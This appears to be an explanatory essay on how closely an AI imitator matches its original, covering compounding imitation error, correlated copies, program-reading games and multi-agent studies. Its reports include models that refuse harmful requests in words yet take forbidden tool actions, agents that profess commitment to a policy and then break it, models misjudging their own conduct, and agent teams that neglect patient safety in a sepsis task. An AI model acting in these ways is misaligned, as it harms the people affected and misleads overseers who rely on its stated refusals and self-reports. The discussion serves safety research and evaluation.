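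In a simple rule-based model of people who give when others give, contributions fell from 48% of the available money to 7%, much as they do among real people, so the human pattern isn't especially hard to reproduce. Eight language models would have passed a one-round test as imitators of human players, but none of them still behaved like human players by the final round.

### How a small error grows

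Researchers in imitation learning have long studied this problem, mostly with robots and games. The standard method, behaviour cloning, records an expert and trains a program to predict what the expert did in each situation. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that a mistake can put the program in a situation the expert never encountered, where it has no training and may make further mistakes.

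Write e for the average chance of a mistake per step in the situations the expert gets into, and suppose that a wrong step costs 1. If a mistake is equally likely at each of T steps, the chance that the first one comes at step t is at most e, and it can spoil that step and all T − t steps after it. Adding these up gives

e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2,

or about half of eT². The bound itself is eT², because the mistakes might be concentrated at the start. An average of e over T steps allows a chance of eT at the first step, and that mistake can spoil all T steps.

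Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which the growth really happens. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4e) + 1/2.

This formula arises, for example, in a status log where every entry should repeat the one before. A program copies the previous entry but flips it by accident with probability e. During training, the previous entry is always correct, so the program's copy is wrong with probability e. In use, the program copies its own previous entry, so after one flip its entries stay wrong until it flips again.

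With e = 0.001, a log of 100 entries has 4.7 wrong entries on average, compared with the 0.1 expected from the training error. A log of 1,000 entries has about 284 wrong entries instead of one. In longer logs, the share of wrong entries grows more slowly, because even random guesses are right half the time.

The earlier bound of Td was linear in T because it limited only the chance of divergence. It also assumed a small mismatch after every possible history, but recordings of an expert provide only e, which covers the expert's own histories.

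The imitator's extra cost is much smaller if the expert could quickly correct a mistake. Suppose that one wrong action, followed by expert play from then on, adds at most u to the total cost. Ross and colleagues prove that the imitator's extra cost is then at most uTe. With u = 5, T = 1,000 and e = 0.001, that is 5, while eT² is 1,000. But here e must be the error rate in the situations that the imitator's own actions lead to, and recordings of the expert don't provide those situations.

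The remedy, DAgger, collects the missing data by running the imitator and having the expert label each situation it reaches with the right action. The imitator then trains again on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. The expert must be available throughout, so the method is better suited to imitating a person at a security desk than an enormous question tree.

### When the growth is slower or faster

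Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that quadratic growth is less common than the textbook result suggests. They analyse training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises an imitator heavily for giving a low probability to something the expert did. Language models normally train this way. For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, the imitator's shortfall is then at most of the order of

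R × log N / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward for a run, N the number of policies the imitator could learn, and n the number of recorded runs. The length of the run doesn't appear. The result assumes that the expert's policy is among the N and that the imitator uses one policy throughout instead of learning a separate one for each step.

Length matters again if each step earns its own reward, because R then grows with the number of steps, but the growth is still linear. When experts choose at random, the number of recorded runs needed can grow with the square of the length, unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above. This applies to most of the originals here, since people and language models vary their answers. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall didn't increase with the length of the run. Results for text generation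 were similar but, in the researchers' words, "more nuanced".

Errors can also grow much faster than T². *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers machines whose actions are quantities, such as a steering angle, instead of items from a list. No imitator reproduces an exact angle every time, so small errors are unavoidable. The paper proves that if the imitator is a smooth function of its situation, with at most some uniform noise, its error in use can be exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data. An error of 0.001 that grows by 10% a step, for example, reaches 13.8 after 100 steps.

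This happens even when the machine is stable, meaning that it settles down by itself if left alone. The proof uses two machines that an imitator can't distinguish using the expert's recordings. The expert steadies each with a different correction, and the correction for one machine destabilises the other. An imitator that did nothing would be safe on both but would imitate the expert poorly, while one that copies the expert well will destabilise one of them. In the paper's simulation, random control inputs eventually did better than behaviour cloning.

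Some common robotics techniques avoid the problem, such as choosing several actions at a time and carrying them out without observing anything in between, or learning from recordings in which the expert visits a wide range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both and cites evidence that changing the learning procedure alone can't prevent exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the machine is already unstable on its own, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid that growth.

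Language models choose from a list of tokens, so they fall under the milder results, but a small error per step can still matter greatly. In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky (2015) imagines an important remark that a person would make at least once in 100 rounds of instructions, though the best guess for any single round is that they won't make it. If the person makes the remark with probability 0.01 in each round, they make it at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, but an imitator that always gives the likeliest reply, as a language model does at temperature 0, never makes it. Yudkowsky expects the objection that a person who hadn't made the remark in 99 rounds would almost certainly make it in the last. He replies that there may be no last round, only a gradual decline over a million rounds.

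An exact imitator has an e of 0 and makes none of these errors. Compounding is a reason to test long runs, especially those in which the imitator's own outputs have changed its later inputs.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A tester also has to decide what counts as an answer. A chatbot produces text for someone to read, while an agent also produces tool calls, which are structured commands that other software carries out. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation also refuses to act on it.

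The test used 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each request came in a chat version and in versions where the model had tools for tasks such as placing a trade or changing a student's grade. Simple programs checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected data or leaving out a required authorisation. The main measure is how often a model that refused a harmful request in chat took a forbidden action on the same request when it had tools.

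| Model | Refused in chat | Then acted, overall | Then acted, neutral instructions | Then acted, safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen3 refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but when it had tools, it took a forbidden action on about 150 of those 289. The overall figures also include a set of instructions that encouraged tool use. Safety reminders helped every model and nearly closed the gap between what the model refused in chat and what it did with tools for Gemma 3 and Command R.

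Command R's low rate is less of a success than it appears, because it comes mainly from how rarely the model called a tool. It did so on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The checks also flagged 1.4–3.4% of the harmless requests, which is too few to explain the gap.

The tool versions named particular tools and the chat versions didn't, so they were different queries, and a model can respond to them differently without giving two responses to one query, which is what would violate query equivalence. The comparison does show that a match in chat is weak evidence of a match with tools. Even if an imitator and its original refused exactly the same requests in chat, the imitator might act on a request that the original refused when both had tools.

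*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) finds that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls that models made came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. Those turns would count as refusals in a record of the text alone, so here the comparison catches the problem only if the query boundary includes the tool calls.

### Asking a model what it would do

Long runs with tools are expensive to test, so asking an imitator how it would behave would be convenient. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how informative the replies are. They measured 12 versions of language models on nine evaluations of behaviour, including misuse of tools and lying under pressure, and asked each model to predict how often it would show each behaviour. In one evaluation, they disputed a model's correct answers and counted how often it gave in. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject,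 but it sometimes gave in, more often in some subjects than in others.

Across all the evaluations, the average correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models were given the exact questions. But their predictions correlated just as well with their behaviour (0.28) when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general", and the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated better with a model's behaviour (0.35) than its own prediction did. The models' predictions seem to reflect something about how AI assistants behave, but little about how they differ from one another. Models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

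In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents said in every run that they were strongly committed to a policy, then broke it under pressure in 2.9–6.2% of runs, depending on the model. An operator who only asked the agents about the policy would have judged every run compliant.

Sometimes a model's words also predict its actions very well. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes simulated auctions in which models wrote a plan before bidding. When the plan named an amount, that amount correlated with the bid at 0.97–0.99 and differed from it by 28 to 82 cents on average. The results probably differ because these models stated one specific bid just before making it, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked for general predictions about conduct. A plan also becomes part of the text from which the model produces its bid. These results are a reason to read an agent's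 plan during a run rather than interview the agent beforehand.

### From letters to bodies

People had debated how much of a system's behaviour a test should include long before language models had tools. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, arranges tests of whether a machine matches a person in a hierarchy:

- t1, where t is for "toy", covers a fragment of what people can do, such as playing chess.
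- T2 covers everything people can do by exchanging words, as a pen-pal would, for a lifetime if need be.
- T3 adds everything a body can do among objects and other people, so the candidate has to be a robot.
- T4 adds the workings inside, such as brain activity, though the parts can be synthetic.
- T5 covers every difference that anyone could measure, down to the molecules.

T2 is Turing's test without the time limit that Block's lookup table needs. Harnad insists that the test last a lifetime and involve many correspondents, because fooling some judges for an evening proves little. A lifelong test would therefore cover responses to long conversation histories as well as to first questions.

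He thinks words are still too narrow a test. A pen-pal could enclose a photograph or a blue object and ask for an opinion of it, and a computer without senses couldn't give one. He also argues that words get their meaning from interaction with the things they refer to. He chooses T3 as the right test. He asks us to suppose that nine friends of 40 years turn out to be artificial. Three match people only at T3, three also at T4 and three at T5, so some don't bleed when cut. He expects nearly everyone to agree that none of the nine should lose their civil rights.

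That argument is about which machines have minds, and where to draw the line depends on the question. A language-model agent falls between T2 and T3. It only exchanges symbols, like a pen-pal, but some of those symbols move money. A test of its words alone would be T2, and the chat experiments show how much that misses. Including its tool calls brings the test partway to T3.

T3 also doesn't guarantee the same heat, radio noise or electricity use. A robot could pass it by doing everything a person does, yet draw ten times the power. Harnad admits that the boundary of T3 is unclear, since blushing and a racing heart arguably belong to it. Only T5 would guarantee that the imitator has the same physical side effects as the original.

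### The person who didn't answer the questions

Even replacing a person with a molecule-for-molecule copy changes one thing, because the person hasn't done the work the copy did. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed an AI that takes orders from a person, and whether most of those orders could be replaced with predictions of what the person would say. Christiano claimed that the new arrangement would fail catastrophically only if a prediction was wrong or the old arrangement would have failed too. Yudkowsky largely agreed, but added the condition that the person's behaviour must not change because they are "not actually familiar with the last 99 simulated questions".

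Suppose a security analyst would have looked at 99 lines from a log, one at a time, and noticed around the sixtieth that the same address kept coming up. An equivalent imitator has to reflect this in its answers, because its answers depend on the history just as the analyst's would. But the analyst has noticed nothing, having spent the morning on something else. If the hundredth line then goes to the analyst, the probability that they call it suspicious is

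O(suspicious | no history, q) instead of O(suspicious | 99 exchanges, q).

The first might be 0.1 and the second 0.9. The run can now differ from one in which the analyst answered everything, even though the imitator made no mistake.

This matters for safety schemes in which a person stays available to make hard decisions, such as the method of Cohen and colleagues, where the imitator hands those decisions back to the demonstrator. Their mathematics allows the demonstrator's choice to depend on the whole history, so a real person in that role would have to know it. The analyst could read the 99 exchanges first, but that takes time, and a pattern may be harder to notice when reading someone else's answers than when working through the lines.

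Answering questions can also make a person worse at it. After 99 log lines the analyst may be tired and careless, and an exact imitator has to reproduce the tired answers too. A rested analyst might handle the hundredth line better than either. Answering questions also has effects that don't appear in the transcript. An analyst who does it for a year learns the network and can train a successor. If an imitator does it instead, the company gets the same answers but ends the year with a less experienced analyst.

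### Answers that change the facts

Some answers stay true only if few people act on them. Suppose a local expert knows that the coast road takes 30 minutes, plus one more minute for every 1,000 drivers who choose it that morning, and that the inland road always takes 40. About 100 people ask the expert each day which road is quicker, and the expert correctly answers that the coast road is.

Suppose an expert advises drivers to take the coast road, and this advice is correct for up to 10,000 drivers. An imitator gives the same advice for less money to 20,000 drivers, more than the expert could ever have reached. The coast road now takes 50 minutes, and everyone who follows the advice loses ten minutes. Each answer still matches what the expert would have said, but the imitator made the advice wrong by giving it to so many drivers. A better adviser would send only 10,000 drivers along the coast,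 but it would no longer imitate the expert exactly.

The transcript result still holds for each driver's conversation. But it compares two systems in the same environment, and here the environment changes with the number of people who receive the answer. Putting that number into the query could fix this. An expert who hears that 20,000 drivers will get the same advice may well answer differently, and an equivalent imitator would then have to do so too. But queries rarely include such information, and one person's experience may be a poor guide to advising a whole city.

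Answers can also change people's tastes and beliefs, which would be harder to notice than a traffic jam. Pan describes some hypothetical cases but offers no measurements for them. A writing assistant might nudge users towards its own style. Its later suggestions would then seem more helpful, and many writers could eventually sound alike. A search engine that learns from user satisfaction might come to favour articles that confirm what people already believe.

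If the writing assistant exactly imitated a human editor, it would give each writer the same suggestions the editor would have given. The editor might have influenced a few dozen writers, while thousands of others had different editors. The assistant could influence millions, and a style that was distinctive when the editor recommended it would become the ordinary way to write.

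## Several copies of one system

A writing assistant with millions of users runs millions of copies at once, but query equivalence covers only one copy at a time. Suppose the editor it imitates would recommend a semicolon in a certain sentence with probability 0.6, and a thousand writers ask about that sentence. An equivalent assistant might recommend the semicolon to about 600 of them, or it might have a 0.6 chance of recommending it to all of them and a 0.4 chance of recommending it to none.

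The joint distribution of several copies' answers gives the probability of each possible combination. It matters whenever the copies vote, check each other's work or share a resource, but one copy's answer distribution doesn't determine it.

### One hundred and one answerers

Suppose 101 answerers each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the majority decides. If they are independent, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of

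(101 choose k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ

for k from 51 to 101, which is about 98%. On average 60.6 of them are right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so it takes unusually bad luck for the number to fall to 50.

Now suppose the 101 answerers are copies of one program that all start from the same random seed. They all give the same answer, so the majority is right only 60% of the time. A tester who puts each question to one answerer, with a fresh seed each time, sees 60% correct answers in both cases and can't tell the two cases apart.

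Other arrangements give results outside that range, even though each answerer is still right 60% of the time:

| How the answers go together | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Exactly 60 or 61 are right every time | 100% |
| Independent | 98% |
| One shared seed | 60% |
| All 101 are right 20.8% of the time, and exactly 50 otherwise | 20.8% |

A shared seed is easy to detect by asking two copies the same questions at the same time. Copies with a shared seed always agree. Independent copies agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so they would agree on ten questions in a row only about once in 700 attempts. But McDermott's rule against judges comparing notes would forbid this test, because it requires comparing the copies' answers.

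Having many copies makes a difference only where answers are random. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, all its copies give that answer too, and so do all copies of an exact imitator. An accuracy of 60% then means that every copy fails on the same 40% of questions. An exact imitator of one person can replace that person on a panel of 101 different people, but 101 copies of it can't replace the whole panel. The panel could do much better than the copies because its members would fail on different questions.

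### Copies in a question tree

An imitator that fills every node of HCH may draw fresh randomness at each one or use a single shared seed.

Suppose the person in the earlier tree of 88,573 questions misreads one question in 1,000. If each copy has its own randomness, a tree contains about 89 misreadings on average and almost always contains at least one. If one seed decides for all the copies whether they misread, 999 trees in 1,000 contain no misreadings, and in the remaining tree every copy misreads its question. The average number is the same in both cases, but copies can catch each other's mistakes only when each has its own randomness.

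For example, H might ask three copies whether a router still accepts the factory password and take the majority answer. If each copy is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time when the copies are independent, but only 90% when they share a seed. A developer who fixed the seed to make runs reproducible would raise H's error rate from 2.8% to 10% without changing how often each copy is right.

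Giving each copy separate randomness doesn't help with mistakes the person always makes. If H never recognises a certain kind of attack, no copy of H will. Exact imitation preserves this weakness, but the original tree already had it.

### The same prompts in different groups

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave language-model agents one job each and had them choose between two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. In one test, 16 agents running OpenAI's Luna model could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose A, which rejected ten of them. All ten then switched to B, which had been idle, and B rejected eight. All eight went back to A. The same thing happened in all 12 groups. When the agents couldn't see the counts,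 the jobs finished sooner.

The main tests looked at a final round with nine agents left. If m of them choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

The nine agents would complete eight jobs if seven chose A and two chose B. If all nine choose A, they complete only six. If each agent independently chooses A with the same probability, they complete at most 7.40 jobs on average, when that probability is about 0.74.

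Agents running GPT-6.1 Sol all chose A. Ezaki and colleagues then added a number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, without explaining what it was for. In one condition all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other each saw a different number. Both conditions used the same 216 prompts, divided differently into 24 groups.

| Model | Numbers within a group | Requests to A, of 216 | Groups that completed all eight jobs, of 24 | Average jobs completed |
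|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Same | 160 | 0 | 5.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Different | 158 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Same | 142 | 1 | 5.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Different | 144 | 13 | 7.25 |

Counting only individual choices would show almost no difference between the conditions. The numbers didn't help every model, since Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A whatever number it saw.

These agents didn't need a shared seed to act alike, because for most models the prompt they shared led almost every agent to choose A. Ezaki and colleagues could predict the average number of jobs completed to within about 0.06 of a job by assuming that each agent chose independently. Copies of an exact imitator of GPT-6.1 Sol would therefore crowd onto server A just as badly, as long as each copy had its own randomness.

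Replacing a varied group of people with copies of one model is riskier. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compares the routes people and agents choose after the same warning. Of 240 people, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but no agent did. The paper suggests that the agents were too similar, though its design doesn't isolate that cause. It recommends testing whole populations of agents as well as individuals.

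### Programs that compare their texts

So far the copies have affected one another only through their answers. Software agents may also be able to read each other's code, and then they can treat two programs very differently even if both give the same answers.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers games in which each person submits a program to play for them, and every program can read the others. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way get $1 each.

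Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two players' program texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets $3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most $1, so neither gains by switching. He calls such a set of programs a program equilibrium.

Now replace one of the programs with a query-equivalent imitator. The query is the text of the opposing program. The original cooperates only when that text is the original's own, so the imitator must also cooperate only when it reads the original's text. This gives:

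| Pairing | What they do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Original and original | Both cooperate | $3 and $3 |
| Original and imitator | Original defects, imitator cooperates | $5 and $0 |
| Imitator and imitator | Both defect | $1 and $1 |

The imitator does worst against the program it imitates. The original does not cooperate, because the imitator's text differs from its own. The imitator does cooperate, because the original would cooperate with an opponent that had the original's text. A program that compared its opponent's text with its own would avoid this, but it would no longer give the same answers as the original.

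The transcript result doesn't apply here, because the opponent responds to the program's text, which isn't one of its answers. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even adding a comment, which has no effect on what the program does, would cause the original to defect.

Tennenholtz extends the idea to games with any number of players. Each program contains an agreed plan and a punishment for each player who might depart from it. If all the program texts match, every program follows the plan. If one player's text differs, the others hold that player to the lowest payoff they can enforce. This can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player at least that minimum. The scheme would also punish a company that swapped its program for a faster equivalent, even if the company did not intend to depart from the plan.

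### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) credit Howard and McAfee with earlier versions of the text-matching program, but object that it is too brittle because groups of such programs would defect against each other over trivial differences in code. Having each program simulate the other doesn't work either, because each simulation would have to contain another, without end.

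FairBot is a program that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. If those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so both could apparently defect for lack of a proof. Löb's theorem rules this out. According to the theorem, if the axioms prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", they also prove P itself. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument is then:

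1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so B is true.
2. If B has a proof, the first FairBot finds it and cooperates, so A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so if "A and B" has a proof, both are true.
4. The axioms can establish all of this from the two programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".

Each FairBot finds its proof, and both cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a similar derivation for identical copies. But the five steps don't require the programs to be identical, so they also work for FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for some that use different axioms.

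FairBot also cooperates with a query-equivalent imitator, at least in theory. FairBot cooperates when it is given FairBot's text, so the imitator does too. The imitator reaches that answer in a finite number of steps, and the result of any finished calculation can be proved from the axioms. FairBot can therefore prove that the imitator will cooperate. Two imitators also cooperate, because each responds to the other as FairBot would.

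A real FairBot could search only through proofs up to some length. If the imitator is a neural network that does billions of multiplications, a proof of its cooperation that includes them all might exceed the limit, and FairBot would then defect. If a simpler imitator gave the same answers, FairBot might find a short enough proof and cooperate. Cooperation would depend on how easy the imitator's code is to reason about, which can't be determined from its answers.

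FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would earn more by defecting. PrudentBot, another program in the paper, avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove, using slightly stronger axioms, that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

### What the text gives away

A program's text can reveal more than whether it matches another text. An obfuscator would rewrite a program so that it computes the same function but its text reveals no more than its answers to queries. Companies could then hand out programs without giving away how they work. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) proves that no such obfuscator works for every program.

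Their proof constructs a program that defeats any obfuscator:

- Choose two long random strings, α and β, and keep them secret.
- Program C answers β to the input α, and a string of zeros to every other input.
- Program D takes another program as its input and runs it on α. It answers 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.
- A combined program contains both C and D, and the first bit of the input selects which one to run.

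Someone who can only send queries will almost certainly get only zeros back. To get anything else, they would have to guess α, or submit a program to D that happens to turn α into β. With strings of 128 bits, someone who sent C a billion guesses a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding α, and otherwise couldn't tell C from a dummy that answers zeros to everything.

Someone who has the code can take out the part that computes C and feed it to the part that computes D, without understanding either part. D then outputs 1, whereas for the dummy it would almost certainly output 0. Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because a scrambled C still turns α into β and a scrambled D still outputs 1 when given a program that does.

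The full proof must handle circuits, whose inputs have a fixed size, so a scrambled C might be too large to fit into D. Barak and colleagues therefore have D supply the bits of α in encrypted form and carry out logical operations on encrypted bits on request. Someone with C's circuit can then work through it one gate at a time without seeing α. If the result decrypts to β, D reveals α. This version assumes, as most cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Barak and colleagues also construct programs whose complete source code anyone can recover from any other program that computes the same function.

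Anyone who can read the code of a program that computes the function can recover the secret, whether that program is the original or the imitator. The theorem therefore concerns the difference between reading a program and only querying it, and gives no way to tell an imitator from its original.

That difference matters when the original is a person. Suppose H knows the network's master password and would give it only to someone who supplied the right code word. An exact imitator has to do the same, and people can copy the imitator's file and study it on their own computers. The theorem means that developers can't count on a general method to keep a model's file from revealing more than its answers do, though it doesn't show that this particular password would leak.

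Barak and colleagues also define a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires only that two programs of the same size that compute the same function be impossible to tell apart in practice once obfuscated. That would be enough to hide whether a text came from the original or the imitator, if the smaller program were first padded to the size of the larger. They show that this is possible if time doesn't matter, by replacing each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function. Equivalent circuits would then have identical texts, so a comparison of those texts would accept either. But the search would take far too long for a program of any useful size.

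### When two systems compute the same function

Decision theorists ask whether an agent should choose as if it were also choosing for its copy. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses an agent who plays the prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and know that they reason the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

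An agent following causal decision theory chooses the act with the best effects. Its choice has no effect on its twin's, and defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so it defects. The twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000. An agent following functional decision theory instead considers which output of its decision procedure would have the best results. The twin runs the same procedure, so if the output is "cooperate", both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

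On this view, the two choices are linked because both systems compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. The calculators may have different designs, but anyone who sees one display 7336 can expect the same from the other. If both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green wouldn't change the other's color.

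Functional decision theory therefore treats a query-equivalent imitator differently than Tennenholtz's program does. If an agent's answers aren't random and it faces the same question as its imitator, the two compute the same function and the agent should cooperate, however different their code is. The agent would first need good reason to believe they are equivalent, and a finite number of test questions couldn't prove that.

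The imitator may run before the original makes its choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and another containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and left it empty otherwise. She might make her prediction by running an imitator of the agent. Agents who take only the closed box average $990,000, while those who take both average $11,000. Causal decision theory still recommends taking both, because the money is already in place. Its defenders say that the problem rewards irrational people.

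Much of the dispute is about what it means to imagine a different choice. If a function gives a certain output, it does so by logical necessity, so supposing that it gave another is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 equals something other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this functional decision theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They reply that mathematicians reason well about unproved claims that may turn out to be contradictions, which makes the problem look less hopeless but doesn't supply the missing account.

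Randomness weakens the link between an agent's choice and its imitator's. If each independently cooperates with probability 0.6, they make different choices 48% of the time.

If the nine agents choosing between servers all choose server A, each has a 67% chance of completing its job. If each chooses A with probability 0.74, that chance rises to about 82%. An agent that treated its choice as setting the probability for all nine would pick 0.74. An agent that held the other eight fixed at 0.74 would always choose A, because A would then be the less crowded server for its size. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that this incentive disappears only at a probability of 0.81, where the group completes slightly fewer jobs. The actual models did neither, and Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time, even after learning that nine agents remained.

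### One agent or a team of nine

Agents can also behave differently in a team because the team gives them different jobs. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine that ran on the same model. A project manager divided the task into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message one another. The paper tested five Claude models, usually with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

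One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but a missed case is fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445.

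Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. For Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with the team's programs than with the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, agents built a news recommender and had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The gap on one task is therefore a poor predictor of the gap on another.

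Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points, so they statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

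This evidence is good but not conclusive. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. In a further test on consulting proposals, a similar combination worked best for Opus 4.1.

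A question tree divides work even more finely than these teams do. The copy of H that checks one log line can't see what the final recommendation will do to the network. If each copy keeps to its own question, only the person at the top may be able to notice a harmful result. An exact imitator of the tree would have the same weakness.

### Agents that serve different people

The nine agents shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each work for a different person but draw on the same limited resource. They used up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings:

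- researchers who share a budget for running AI jobs overnight;
- programmers whose corrections compete for testing machines before a software release;
- patients who need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic;
- groups who order food or book a trip together.

They compared a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, with teams in which each person had their own agent. Some teams could exchange messages and others couldn't. The results for two Claude models, with messages allowed, were:

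| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient booked and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the shared-budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to 16. Without messages, the teams reached only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

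At the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did worse with messages, succeeding in 69.5% of cases compared with 81.0% without them. Better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. Paliskara and colleagues had told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call.

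Besides being a single agent, the coordinator had the advantage of receiving everyone's requests directly. Agents in a team had to learn about other people's needs through messages or shared records. The comparison therefore shows the combined disadvantage of dividing the work and the information, which can't all be attributed to the number of agents.

Both studies compare different arrangements of agents, not an imitator with its original. The prompts also differ between arrangements, as they did between the chat and tool versions of a harmful request. If exact imitators with separate randomness replaced all nine members of the sepsis team, and the members affected one another only through messages and files, the team would be just as likely to miss a case. A developer who had tested only a single imitator against a single original would know that the two teams matched, but not how badly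 they might perform.

Those conditions are easy to break, because team members also respond to timing. In the group orders and bookings, one person made a special request, and in 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the request had gone out to the agent that completed it. But that agent had the request in its context at the decisive moment in only 47–67% of runs. The team honoured the request in 56–68% of runs when the agent had it in context, and in 19–36% when it didn't. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs with a check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. The team honoured the request in 73.1% of those reruns, and in 45.5% of reruns without the check. An imitator that gave the same answers as the original but worked ten times faster might place more orders before the messages arrived.
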